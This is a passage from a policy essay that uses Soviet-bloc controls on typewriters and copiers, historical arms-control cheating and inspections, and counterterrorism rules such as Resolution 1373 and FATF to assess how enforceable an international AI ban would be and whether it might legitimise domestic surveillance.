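The best-known Soviet underground periodical, the *Chronicle of Current Events*, recorded arrests, trials and prison conditions from 1968 to 1983. Its editors produced more than 60 issues on typewriters, using carbon paper and very thin sheets to make several copies at once. Readers retyped them and passed them on. Some copies reached the West, and foreign radio stations broadcast the contents back to a far larger Soviet audience.

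The KGB badly damaged the *Chronicle*. Its first editor, Natalya Gorbanevskaya, was sent to a psychiatric hospital. In 1972 the KGB warned that new issues would lead to new arrests, and the *Chronicle* stopped appearing for a year and a half. Two later editors, Sergei Kovalev and Tatyana Velikanova, were sent to labour camps, and the *Chronicle* ended after another arrest in 1983. It had reported on 424 political trials, in which the courts convicted all 753 defendants.

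A simple model shows why the police could suppress retyped texts without catching every typist. Suppose each typing produces *k* readable copies, and a fraction *f* of the people who receive one retype it. Each copy then leads to *kf* new ones on average. The text keeps spreading if

*kf* > 1

and dies out if *kf* is lower. With six copies per typing, it spreads as long as more than one reader in six retypes it. If fear reduces that to one in ten, *kf* is 0.6, and the first six copies lead to an average total of only 15 (6 divided by 1 − 0.6). With a duplicator that makes 1,000 copies, however, one willing reader in 1,000 is enough.

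Polish underground publishers used smuggled duplicators and offset presses, state printing works at night, and home-made silk screens with ink mixed from washing paste. *Tygodnik Mazowsze*, the largest underground weekly, published 290 issues between 1982 and 1989, some in runs of up to 80,000 copies. Other underground publishers produced several thousand books and pamphlets between the late 1970s and 1989.

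None of this was legal. A Polish government regulation, replacing rules that went back to 1949, required owners of listed printing equipment to register it again by the end of 1984. The police raided printing shops and jailed printers, but there were always other shops and printers.

| | Controls on machines | What underground publishers mostly used | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | Permits for typewriters, no private copiers | Home-made equipment, open letters | Very small |
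| Soviet Union | Type samples from offices and shops, locked copiers | Typewriters and carbon paper | Several copies per typing |
| East Germany | Registration and permits for printing and duplicating | Duplicators in churches | Hundreds to a few thousand copies |
| Poland | Registration of printing equipment | Duplicators, silk screens, presses | Up to 80,000 copies an issue |

The written rules differed much less than the results. Poland had an enormous opposition. The trade union Solidarity had nearly 10 million members before the government declared martial law in December 1981, so people everywhere were willing to hide a press or carry a parcel. The Catholic Church offered meeting places, and Western trade unions, émigrés and the CIA supplied money and equipment. In 1986 the government released its political prisoners and afterwards relied more on fines and on confiscating the cars that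 carried illegal books. Publishers set up an insurance fund to cover such losses, which reduced *F* in the earlier deterrence model.

East Germany's experience suggests that the size of the police does not by itself determine how well such controls work. Its secret police, the Stasi, was much larger for its population than Romania's, and had many rules to use against the opposition. In a Stasi thesis on fighting the opposition, Lubas, Eschberger and Ludwig (1983) list the regulations on printing and duplicating alongside those on the post, customs, public collections and lotteries. But Protestant churches could duplicate material for internal use, and environmental and peace groups printed under that label. In November 1987 the Stasi raided a church library in East Berlin and arrested people at the press. Vigils and Western television coverage followed, and the authorities soon released those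 arrested. The government wanted good relations with the churches and with West Germany, which limited how it could use its police.

### Could a censor allow personal computers?

By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had been building large computers for thirty years but had very few small ones. Loren Graham, a historian of Soviet science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in the Washington Post in 1984 that personal computers posed an unusual problem for the Soviet leadership. The leadership had managed nuclear power and space flight through large state organisations, but a personal computer gave its user control over information and, with a printer, the means to print copies of it.

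The leadership soon decided that the country needed computers anyway. In March 1985 it ordered secondary schools to start teaching computing that September. The programme owed much to the computer scientist Andrei Ershov, who had called programming a second literacy. Hardly any of the country's 60,000 or so schools had a computer, so most pupils learned to program with pencil and paper. The government bought several thousand Yamaha computers from Japan and promised many more Soviet-made ones, which factories delivered late and in small numbers.

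Soviet officials were more permissive with home computers than with copiers. The government taught teenagers to program, and in 1983 *Radio*, an official magazine for electronics hobbyists, began publishing instructions for building a computer, so the government is unlikely to have been mainly afraid of the machines. Home computers were still expensive and scarce. Shops sold a Soviet model, the BK-0010, for about 650 roubles, more than three months' average pay. According to a widely quoted estimate, the country had around 200,000 personal computers in 1987, while the United States had about 25 million.

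Western export controls explain part of the shortage. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan agreed through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, on what they would not sell to communist countries. CoCom restricted advanced computers and chip-making equipment, and Soviet agents worked hard to evade the restrictions. But in 1984 its members agreed to relax the limits on simple home computers. Poland was under the same embargo, yet its state-run hard-currency shops were selling Ataris the following year, and Poles brought in many more from the West. The Soviet government could have allowed more such imports, though it was short of foreign currency and preferred to spend it on grain and machinery.

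The larger cause was probably the way Soviet industry was run. Planners rewarded factories much more for the number of units they produced than for whether the units worked, and rival ministries built incompatible machines. At the end of the 1960s the government decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers. This gave it access to a lot of software but committed many of its best engineers to an American design that was already several years old.

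Later historians of Soviet computing describe a political obstacle other than fear of dissidents, namely officials protecting themselves from one another. Slava Gerovitch and Benjamin Peters both examine why the Soviet Union never built the national computer network that the cyberneticist Viktor Glushkov proposed in the 1960s to manage the economy. Peters mainly blames the ministries, which fought over who would control the network and did not want outsiders to see their figures. Gerovitch also stresses that officials feared losing power to the network's designers.

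No one has measured how much political control and production failures each contributed to the shortage of Soviet home computers. Graham was right that the authorities worried about printers and copies, as the locked Xerox machines show. But the state mostly failed to make home computers, and the shortage would have been severe even under a government that did not care what people printed. The small number of these computers is therefore not proof that an authoritarian state can suppress computing.

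The state's hostility to new ideas also didn't stop it from developing technology for its own use. Mikoyan recalls that the party once condemned cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as "anti-Soviet". Soviet engineers were building computers for the military in the early 1950s, while newspapers were attacking cybernetics.

### How far AI resembles a typewriter

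A typewriter is cheap, easy to hide and useful on its own. The few data centres that can train a leading AI model are more like the Soviet Union's state printing works, where censors made sure that hardly any dissident text was printed. Because the state controlled the large machines, its opponents had to type their texts a few carbon copies at a time.

A ban that closed the large data centres might push illegal AI work down to a small scale in the same way. Whether that would be enough depends on what people can do at that scale. The *Chronicle* needed very few copies because foreign radio stations broadcast its contents. Someone training a model on a few dozen hidden chips would have no such outside help unless a government breaking the ban provided it.

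An open-weight model is more like a typed copy than a typewriter, because each person who downloads it can pass on a copy in minutes. In the mathematical model above, *k* is then practically unlimited, and the police would have to reduce *f* almost to zero. Copies of an AI model also don't degrade, whereas carbon copies became hard to read after the first few sheets and retyping introduced mistakes.

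Type samples have no good equivalent for models either. They worked because every typed page carried evidence of the machine that produced it, whereas a copied model file contains nothing that shows whose computer it came from. Governments could require companies to mark the copies they hand out, but that would help only with models released after the rule took effect, and a skilled user might remove the mark.

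The controls also had a different purpose from a ban on autonomous AI. Soviet censors could tolerate an illegal poem, and even the *Chronicle* did not bring down the state in fifteen years, but a ban on AI so dangerous that no copy may escape would fail if even one did. Romania came closest to the control such a ban would require. It did so by making people afraid of everything they might write or say, even to friends, and its typewriter register was a small part of that effort.

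Many dissidents accepted prison for their cause, so the precedent may understate how well police could deter hobbyists. Arrested hobbyists would also attract less public sympathy, so the kind of protests that restrained the East German government would be less likely to restrain a government enforcing the ban.

### What the controls cost

Registering typewriters took little police time and was a greater burden on people with innocent work to do. If Romania had 500,000 typewriters and each annual inspection took a quarter of an hour, the inspections would have taken 125,000 hours a year, or the work of about 70 full-time officers.

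Mikoyan says that the permission system hindered researchers and much of the bureaucracy. Even small delays add up when they affect everyone who reads or writes for a living. The Soviet Union had about 1.5 million scientific workers in the mid-1980s. If permits, locked rooms and restricted libraries had taken two hours out of each worker's forty-hour week, the country would have lost the equivalent of 75,000 researchers. The two hours are a guess, and bribery would have saved some of that time.

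The controls also discouraged invention. The physicist Vladimir Fridkin built a working photocopier in Moscow in 1953, a few years before Xerox sold its first successful office model. Colleagues came to his laboratory to copy articles from foreign journals. According to Fridkin, security officials at his institute then had the machine destroyed because people might use it to copy forbidden texts.

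Even the leadership suffered from poor information. According to *The materiality of secrets* (Siddiqi, 2023), so many Soviet documents were secret that a person was less likely to come across one that could circulate freely. Mikoyan recalls that officials closely followed the CIA's forecasts of the Soviet grain harvest. The agency used satellite photographs and could publish its findings before the Soviet authorities had informed their own leaders, who often received inflated figures from regional officials. Copier rules were only one part of this system, so most of these problems would have remained without them.

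These losses weakened the Soviet Union against the West because Western offices could copy freely. A worldwide ban on autonomous AI would be different, since every member that complied would give up the same technology. An authoritarian government would repeat the Soviet mistake if it went further than the treaty and restricted tool AI, for example by making engineers ask permission to use a chatbot that their competitors abroad could use freely. Romania's police faced a similar choice in 1983 because they could not tell in advance which typewriter would be used to produce a leaflet. They made every owner ask permission, including those who only wanted to type invoices.

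## Which governments keep arms-control treaties

Dodge and Hochberg cite the Soviet Union, and Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, as evidence that democracies obey treaties and autocracies cheat. The Soviet record only partly supports this claim. The Soviet government broke the international ban on germ weapons on an enormous scale, but it also kept a treaty that let inspectors in. The German case weakens the claim because Germany began cheating while it was a democracy.

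### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

The United States announced in November 1969 that it was ending its germ-weapons programme. Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a treaty banning such weapons everywhere. The British draft included inspections and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

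At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reconstructs the decision largely from interviews with former weapons scientists. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a well-connected chemist, persuaded the leaders that genetic engineering would make new germ weapons possible. Several of the scientists said that Ovchinnikov cared little about weapons but wanted political influence and money for biology, and that these were easier to get for weapons than for medicines. A secret order of 1971 set up Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation that ran much of the work.

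Soviet officials may also have believed that the Americans were still cheating. The United States destroyed its stocks in front of journalists and let four Soviet officials tour its former laboratories in August 1972, but the Soviet health minister complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told the scientists that the American programme continued in secret. Until 1971, American intelligence had encouraged this belief by passing false reports of a hidden programme through a double agent. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with Soviet officials that the false reports did not affect the Soviet decision to cheat. Even so, a very open government failed to convince its rival that it had stopped, and convincing a rival would be harder still with AI research.

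The Soviet germ-weapons programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities under several ministries, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight factories were ready to start producing thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. The programme was even more secret than the nuclear one because, as Zilinskas points out, it was illegal.

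In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, and the wind carried them over part of the city and six villages. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The American government voiced its suspicions in 1980 but had no right to visit the plant, and some respected Western scientists found the meat story plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, led a team to the city in 1992 and found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. The authorities had moved production to Kazakhstan long before the visit.

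The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main research institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. The American and British governments protested in March 1990 and raised the matter up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted that it existed in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but left the same officers in charge. After more defections, Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to foreign visitors. Its negotiators then obstructed the arrangements until the talks ended in 1996, and the three main military laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

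Other governments therefore waited more than 14 years after the treaty came into force for solid proof. If 1,000 people knew enough to expose the programme, each could have had at most about a 1 in 20,000 chance of doing so each year for the secret to have an even chance of lasting 14 years. The Soviet Union kept the risk roughly that low by rarely letting such people travel, and Pasechnik defected during a business trip to France.

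### The Weimar Republic cheated too

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. The Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, secretly evaded all four bans. The army trained about 120 fighter pilots at a school in Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, and tank crews at another near Kazan. German and Soviet troops practised with chemical weapons at Tomka on the Volga. The German navy kept its submarine designers at work through a company in the Netherlands. Hitler later rearmed on a much greater scale, and from 1935 openly, but he inherited trained officers and tested designs from the republic.

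Germany's free press and parliament exposed some of this. The Manchester Guardian revealed the cooperation with the Soviet army in December 1926. A leading Social Democrat, Philipp Scheidemann, then denounced it in parliament, and the government lost a vote of confidence the next day. But the schools in the Soviet Union stayed open until 1933, because most German politicians considered the treaty unjust and had little wish to enforce it. Dodge and Hochberg expect courts in democracies to uphold treaties, but in 1931 a German court sentenced the editor Carl von Ossietzky to 18 months in prison over an article about the secret air force, which the treaty banned.

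Allied inspectors worked in Germany until early 1927. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), both the British and the French thought this supervision worked, and as the Allies withdrew it, British officials worried that they would no longer be able to tell whether Germany was complying. But the inspectors had no access to Lipetsk, which opened while they were still in Germany.

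Dodge and Hochberg themselves write that other countries knew about the German violations but lacked the political will to respond. In the deterrence condition, *pF* > *b*, the chance of detection *p* was high but the penalty *F* was close to zero. The case is a good argument against relying on a treaty nobody will enforce, but it does not show that democracies keep their promises.

### The same government under different rules

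A fairer test is to compare how one government behaved under different treaties. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, while each other's inspectors watched. During part of that period, Gorbachev was denying that the germ-weapons programme existed.

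The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. American officials later accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile from the late 2000s onwards, which Russia denied. The timing suggests that inspections had helped keep Moscow compliant, although Vladimir Putin's government also had different aims from Gorbachev's.

The Soviet Union also cheated where others could easily see it. It built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. An American satellite spotted the radar in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. Satellites could thus expose a violation within a few years, but exposure did not make the government correct it quickly.

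Democracies have better records, but not perfect ones. In the late 1990s, the CIA built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, without the germs, to learn how to defend against it. American officials disagreed about whether the Biological Weapons Convention allowed this, and The New York Times revealed the work in 2001. In 2000, scientists in South Korea enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium, some of it nearly to weapons grade, without telling international inspectors. Their government reported the enrichment in 2004, after accepting stricter inspections that might well have uncovered it.

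The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has formally found six countries in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. All six were autocracies at the time of the violations. This is the best evidence for Dodge and Hochberg's view, but some democracies that wanted nuclear weapons avoided such findings by staying out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India never joined, and its first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes only.

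### Do treaties change behaviour?

Governments usually keep the treaties they sign, but perhaps only because they sign treaties they would have followed anyway. Political scientists have debated this using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding agreement. Governments that accept it promise not to restrict payments to foreigners for trade and similar purposes. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that governments comply largely to protect their reputations, and estimated that accepting Article VIII made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

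Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, replied that most of this effect came from the kind of state that signs. In data on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997, signatories restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, and non-signatories in 76%. But governments that later signed had begun to change about four years before signing, when the proportion with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The IMF also encouraged governments to sign once they had removed most of their restrictions. Von Stein therefore used a statistical model that allows for unmeasured reasons to sign, such as a new government's commitment to free markets, and concluded that the legal promise itself had little effect.

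Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract governments that already mean to comply and also help keep them compliant later. A government may also change its policy before signing because it knows it will soon have to comply. Simmons and Hopkins put von Stein's estimate at 13 points, compared with Simmons's 27, and found that selection explained only part of the gap. In their reconstruction of von Stein's model, allowing for selection lowered the effect from about 14 to 10 points for countries that had imposed restrictions the year before, and from 16 to 13 for those a year further from their last restrictions. Much of the remaining gap came from other modelling choices, such as how to account for the time since a country's last restriction. When they compared signatories with similar non-signatories, they got results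 close to Simmons's.

The two sides thus disagree more about the size of the effect than about whether signatories differ from other states. Their evidence is also of limited use for an AI ban, because payment restrictions are hard to hide. The data cover only restrictions that the IMF knew about, so they do not measure how often governments break a rule in secret.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer parallel. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in 2016 that its members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons, even after accounting for differences between states that joined and states that didn't.

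Research on whether democracies keep their commitments better gives mixed results. In another article from 2000, Simmons found that countries with a strong rule of law were more likely to honour Article VIII, but that democracy as such did not help. Brett Ashley Leeds's 2003 study of military alliances between 1816 and 1944 found that non-democracies were more likely to break their promises when war came. A year later, Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch concluded that democracies were less reliable allies, partly because a new government may not want to keep its predecessor's commitments.

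Differences among autocracies may matter as much. Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks found in 2014 that dictators with personal control over their governments were much more likely to pursue nuclear weapons than other autocrats. By this measure, Saddam Hussein's Iraq was a greater risk than a state run by a committee of party leaders. The finding also suggests that China has become riskier as Xi Jinping has taken more personal control.

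### Why governments refuse inspectors

Governments that want an arms-control treaty seldom agree to inspections, which is puzzling if inspections work. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts only about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. Coe and Vaynman explain this with the "transparency–security trade-off". An inspector who can tell whether a base contains forbidden weapons may also learn how best to attack it.

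Let *τ* be the chance that monitoring detects a violation. It must be high enough to make cheating unattractive, so it has a minimum, *τ*ₘᵢₙ. It also has a maximum, *τ*ₘₐₓ, above which the inspecting state would learn so much that it would rather exploit its advantage than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if

*τ*ₘᵢₙ ≤ *τ*ₘₐₓ.

Suppose cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 50%, but inspections that raise the chance above 40% would expose the inspected state to attack. No deal is then possible, even if both governments would prefer one. A deal would be possible if inspectors could reach 50% without learning anything else of military value. In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states can always make a deal when monitoring reveals nothing useful in a war, however tempting it would be to cheat.

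Iraq under Saddam Hussein had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam's palaces and the offices of the agency that guarded him. He had good reason to fear the inspectors, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while trying to have him overthrown. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. If China refused to let inspectors into a military AI laboratory, that would be worrying but would not prove that it was cheating.

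Democracies also refuse inspectors. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were. The United States worried that Japanese inspectors would discover too much about its defences in the Philippines. Still, Coe and Vaynman expect closed societies to find inspections riskier, because inspectors could expose more of what their governments hide. Regime type may therefore affect whether a government accepts inspections at least as much as it affects whether the government keeps its promises.

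Governments have found ways around the problem. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could do most of the monitoring. In the INF talks, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. Negotiators settled on a narrower system, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

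A treaty could also ban more than the weapon itself. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have prohibited all motor vehicles, so that nobody would have had to tell a military lorry from a civilian one. The cost to the civilian economy would have been absurd. A limit on all large training runs is a milder version of this. It would stop some harmless AI development, but inspectors would not need to know what a model was for.

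### Leaving a treaty openly

A government that no longer wants to comply can also withdraw. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington naval treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. But the United States has left more major arms agreements than either: the treaty on missile defences in 2002, the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights, in 2020. It also left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began leaving the treaty against landmines because they feared a Russian attack.

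Open withdrawal is better for other members than secret cheating, because they know about it and can respond. But withdrawal is still a serious weakness in a long ban, and elections make it more likely in some democracies. China might reasonably question whether the next American president would stay in a ban that the current one had signed.

The notice a state must give before leaving a treaty may also be too short. A member can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. A state with 100,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's training limit in about seven hours, although a run a thousand times larger than the limit would take almost ten months. A notice period would therefore help only if inspectors kept control of the chips until it ended.

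### China under nuclear inspection

China joined the IAEA in 1984 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. The treaty recognises China as one of five nuclear-armed states, which do not have to accept inspections. China nevertheless offers a list of civilian sites, from which the agency chooses a few to inspect. In 2002 China became the first of the five to bring into force an agreement giving the agency more information, mainly about China's nuclear dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons. The agency has not reported any diversion of material from the Chinese sites it inspects.

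This is a good record, but it covers only places that China chose to open. China stopped publishing figures for its civilian plutonium after reporting its holdings for the end of 2016, although the other countries in the voluntary reporting arrangement continued. In 2021, American researchers using commercial satellite images found around 300 new missile silos under construction in China's northern and western deserts. No treaty forbade the silos, and China had told nobody about them.

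China's exports raise more doubts. In 1995 a state-owned Chinese company sold about 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for uranium centrifuges, to a Pakistani laboratory that was closed to inspectors. The American government found no proof that Chinese leaders had approved the sale, so it did not impose sanctions. In 1996 China promised not to help such facilities again.

An AI treaty modelled on China's nuclear arrangement would let inspectors into some commercial data centres but not military ones. Even if China complied perfectly, other countries would know very little about the laboratories that worried them most.

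### What an AI treaty could copy

| Case | Government | Inspections | Could outsiders see it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons, 1975–92 | Autocracy | None | Hardly | Huge secret violation |
| German rearmament, 1920s | Democracy | Until 1927, only in Germany | Partly | Smaller violations, exposed but barely punished |
| INF missiles, 1988–91 | One of each | Yes | Partly | Both destroyed their missiles |
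| Battleships, 1922–36 | Mostly democracies | None | Yes | Mostly kept until Japan left |
| South Korean uranium, 2000 | Democracy | Limited | No | Tiny violation, later disclosed |

In these cases, inspections and visibility predict compliance better than the form of government does. But von Stein's argument applies to inspections too. Gorbachev may have accepted INF inspectors because he already intended to destroy the missiles, so the inspections may have proved his sincerity more than they changed his behaviour. Such proof would still be valuable in an AI treaty, because a government planning a secret laboratory would have a strong reason to refuse inspectors.

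A large AI data centre, like a battleship, takes a long time to build and is hard to hide. A small one is easier to hide, as germ-weapons laboratories were. A thousand H100s could break MIRI's limit in a month while drawing no more power than many ordinary office and university buildings. Other countries would need inspectors or insiders to monitor sites of this size. Scher and colleagues hope to put tamper-resistant devices on chips, which could do the same job as the sensor at the missile factory and so make inspections easier to accept, particularly for China.

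Insiders would need protection in democracies as well as autocracies. A treaty could require members to exempt from their secrecy laws anyone who reports a violation. Such an exemption might have kept Ossietzky out of prison, but China could sign the clause and ignore it. A right to interview researchers abroad, and to bring their families out with them, would be more useful. The Security Council authorised this for Iraqi scientists in 2002. Members could also promise asylum and money to anyone who brought good evidence. Pasechnik revealed more about Biopreparat than a decade of satellite photographs had, though he had no such promise.

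## Whether a treaty would legitimise domestic surveillance

A government could comply fully with an AI treaty and still use it to justify watching its own citizens more closely. Critics who say a ban would "legitimise" surveillance use the word for three different things. A treaty can give officials new legal authority, provide diplomatic cover that makes foreign criticism easier to dismiss, and bring in money, equipment and training.

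### How an AI treaty could do each

A ban would oblige governments to prevent forbidden AI work at home, so a minister who wanted new search powers could tell parliament that the country had already promised to adopt them. This argument is limited in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights. In countries with weaker courts, the argument might be enough to win those powers. It matters less in China, where the police already have most of the legal powers they want.

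A treaty could give even China useful diplomatic cover. If a government arrested an opposition programmer for running a forbidden AI agent, it could say that it was honouring an international commitment. The governments most afraid of AI would need the arresting government's cooperation and might prefer not to object.

The third kind of help would matter most in poor countries, which could not inventory their chips without foreign money and experts. Some of the equipment, such as electricity meters in data centres, would be of little use against dissidents, but software that searches internet traffic for signs of AI agents could easily search for other things. Evidence from military aid suggests that this kind of support can do serious harm. Oeindrila Dube and Suresh Naidu found in 2015 that when American military aid to Colombia rose, attacks by illegal paramilitary groups increased more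 in places with an army base than elsewhere.

### Resolution 1373

Seventeen days after the 11 September 2001 attacks, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which required every state to criminalise financing terrorism, punish terrorist acts as serious offences, and report its progress to a new committee. The resolution did not define terrorism because, Just Security explains, the Council wanted to respond quickly and negotiating a definition would have reopened old disputes. According to UNODC (2019), the UN's office on drugs and crime, no counterterrorism resolution mentioned states' duty to protect human rights until 2003. The Council added a partial definition in 2004, but The Global Observatory's *Human Rights and Counterterrorism* (2021) finds that the gap persists and attributes the widespread misuse of terrorism laws against activists to it.

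Governments supplied their own definitions of terrorism. According to a document in the Atlas of Torture, the UN human rights office reviewed some of the early reports to the committee and found that certain states counted non-violent activities as terrorism. Some governments later cited the resolution to justify repression.

The best evidence on the effects of counterterrorism laws comes from *Counterterrorist Legislation and Respect for Civil Liberties* (Shor, Baccini and colleagues, 2017). They scored 142 countries each year from 1976 to 2009 on how far they restricted expression, religion, assembly and movement, and looked at the scores in the year after a government passed a counterterrorism law. Across all countries, they found a clear effect only on freedom of expression. But in countries with low to middling repression, a new law raised the odds of a worse score by between 58% and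 126%, depending on how repressive the country already was. A 10% chance of a worse score, for example, would rise to between 15% and 20%.

In the freest countries, such as those of northern Europe, the laws made no clear difference. In the most repressive, including China, Russia and Iran, the estimates suggested less repression, though most were too imprecise to rely on. Countries already near the top of the repression scale also have little room to score worse.

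A simple model would produce this pattern. Suppose a government gains *g* from a crackdown and pays a cost *h* in protests, lawsuits and foreign criticism. It cracks down if *g* is larger than *h*. An international instrument that lowers the cost by *d* changes the decision only if

*h* − *d* < *g* < *h*.

If *h* is 10 and *d* is 3, a government that gains 12 from a crackdown would crack down anyway, and one that gains 4 still would not. Only governments that gain between 7 and 10 would change their behaviour. These are likely to be partly free states, which have opponents worth silencing and courts or donors that sometimes constrain them.

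None of this isolates the effect of Resolution 1373. Shor and colleagues measured national laws, and a government that already plans a crackdown may pass a law before carrying it out. Countries were adopting about forty counterterrorism laws a year in the 1990s, and the attacks of 2001 would have prompted many more without the resolution. The resolution probably made these laws spread faster, especially to countries with little terrorism, but nobody can say by how much.

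China's policy in Xinjiang is a clearer example of diplomatic cover. Within weeks of the September 11 attacks, Chinese officials were presenting Uyghur separatism as part of international terrorism. In September 2002 the Security Council, with American support, added a small Uyghur militant group to an existing sanctions list. China had already begun its "Strike Hard" campaign in Xinjiang in 1996, but the UN gave it respectable language for the repression, and Chinese officials were still using that language when they detained Uyghurs en masse from 2017.

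### Recommendation 8

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) adopted a rule on non-profit organisations in October 2001, later renumbered Recommendation 8, to stop terrorists from raising money through charities. Until 2016 the text called non-profits "particularly vulnerable" to terrorist abuse, according to the Charity & Security Network, which represents American non-profits.

FATF's recommendations are not a treaty, but governments fear its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. Banks and donors treat a listed country as risky. In Cameroon, the World Bank paid out only 8% of the money for a major programme because of the extra checks and delays, according to Just Security's *Civil Society Donors Should Heed the Risks of FATF Grey List-Induced Panic*. To get off the list, a government has to show that it is doing something, and imposing new rules on charities is an easy way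 to do so.

Some governments overreacted to the FATF standards, and others exploited them. In December 2020, a month before an election, Uganda used a law against money laundering to freeze the accounts of three rights groups and arrest the lawyer Nicholas Opiyo. The government denied targeting critics. Reuters' *How a little-known G7 task force unwittingly helps* found that authorities in Serbia, India, Tanzania and Nigeria had also used laws passed to meet FATF standards to investigate journalists, lawyers or charity workers. *Recording*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes how the standards lend a "veneer of legitimacy" to the suppression of dissidents.

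It is harder to show that these governments would otherwise have left their critics alone. FATF put Kenya on the grey list in 2010 and warned it again in June 2012, and Kenya passed a Prevention of Terrorism Act by October. The timing suggests that FATF's pressure mattered, but Kenya also had its own reasons for such a law, having sent troops into Somalia in 2011 and suffered a series of attacks. A study of eight African countries, summarised by Just Security, found that the repression of civil society in Kenya, Uganda and Nigeria continued after they left the list, which suggests that fear of FATF was not the only motive.

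*Illiberal Norm Diffusion* (Glasius, Schalk and de Lange, 2020) tracked legal restrictions on non-governmental organisations in 96 countries from 1992 to 2016. The number of restrictions began to climb in 1997, four years before FATF adopted its rule, and by 2016 it had at least quadrupled in countries that were not full democracies. Governments copied their neighbours' laws, sometimes almost word for word, but did not consistently respond to protests in neighbouring countries. Many would therefore have restricted these groups without FATF. However, the study did not test FATF's influence separately, and a government looking for a law to copy might well prefer one that an international body had approved.

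FATF began reviewing such side effects in 2021 and amended the recommendation in November 2023, 22 years after first adopting it. FATF (2023) acknowledged that governments had misapplied it and that their disproportionate measures had forced some organisations to stop legitimate work. Under the new text, governments should identify which non-profits are at risk and keep their measures proportionate to that risk. When Nigeria and Burkina Faso finally assessed their non-profits, they found that the vast majority posed very little risk. In February 2025 Burkina Faso nevertheless suspended every association working without government authorisation.

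This history points to a risk in Wagman's proposal to model AI enforcement on FATF. Ratings that affect trade and investment do make governments act, but a government that fears a bad rating may arrest a few programmers to look strict, because that is cheaper than inspecting data centres.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Russia proposed the cybercrime convention, and many democracies joined the negotiations largely to limit what it would contain. Russia wanted it to cover "extremism" and "subversion" too, but the final text mostly deals with hacking, fraud and the sexual abuse of children, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025.

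By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime, including Britain, Canada and two-thirds of the European Union's members, but the United States had not, as Propp (2026) reports in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect and has three, from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. It stays open for signature until 31 December, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*.

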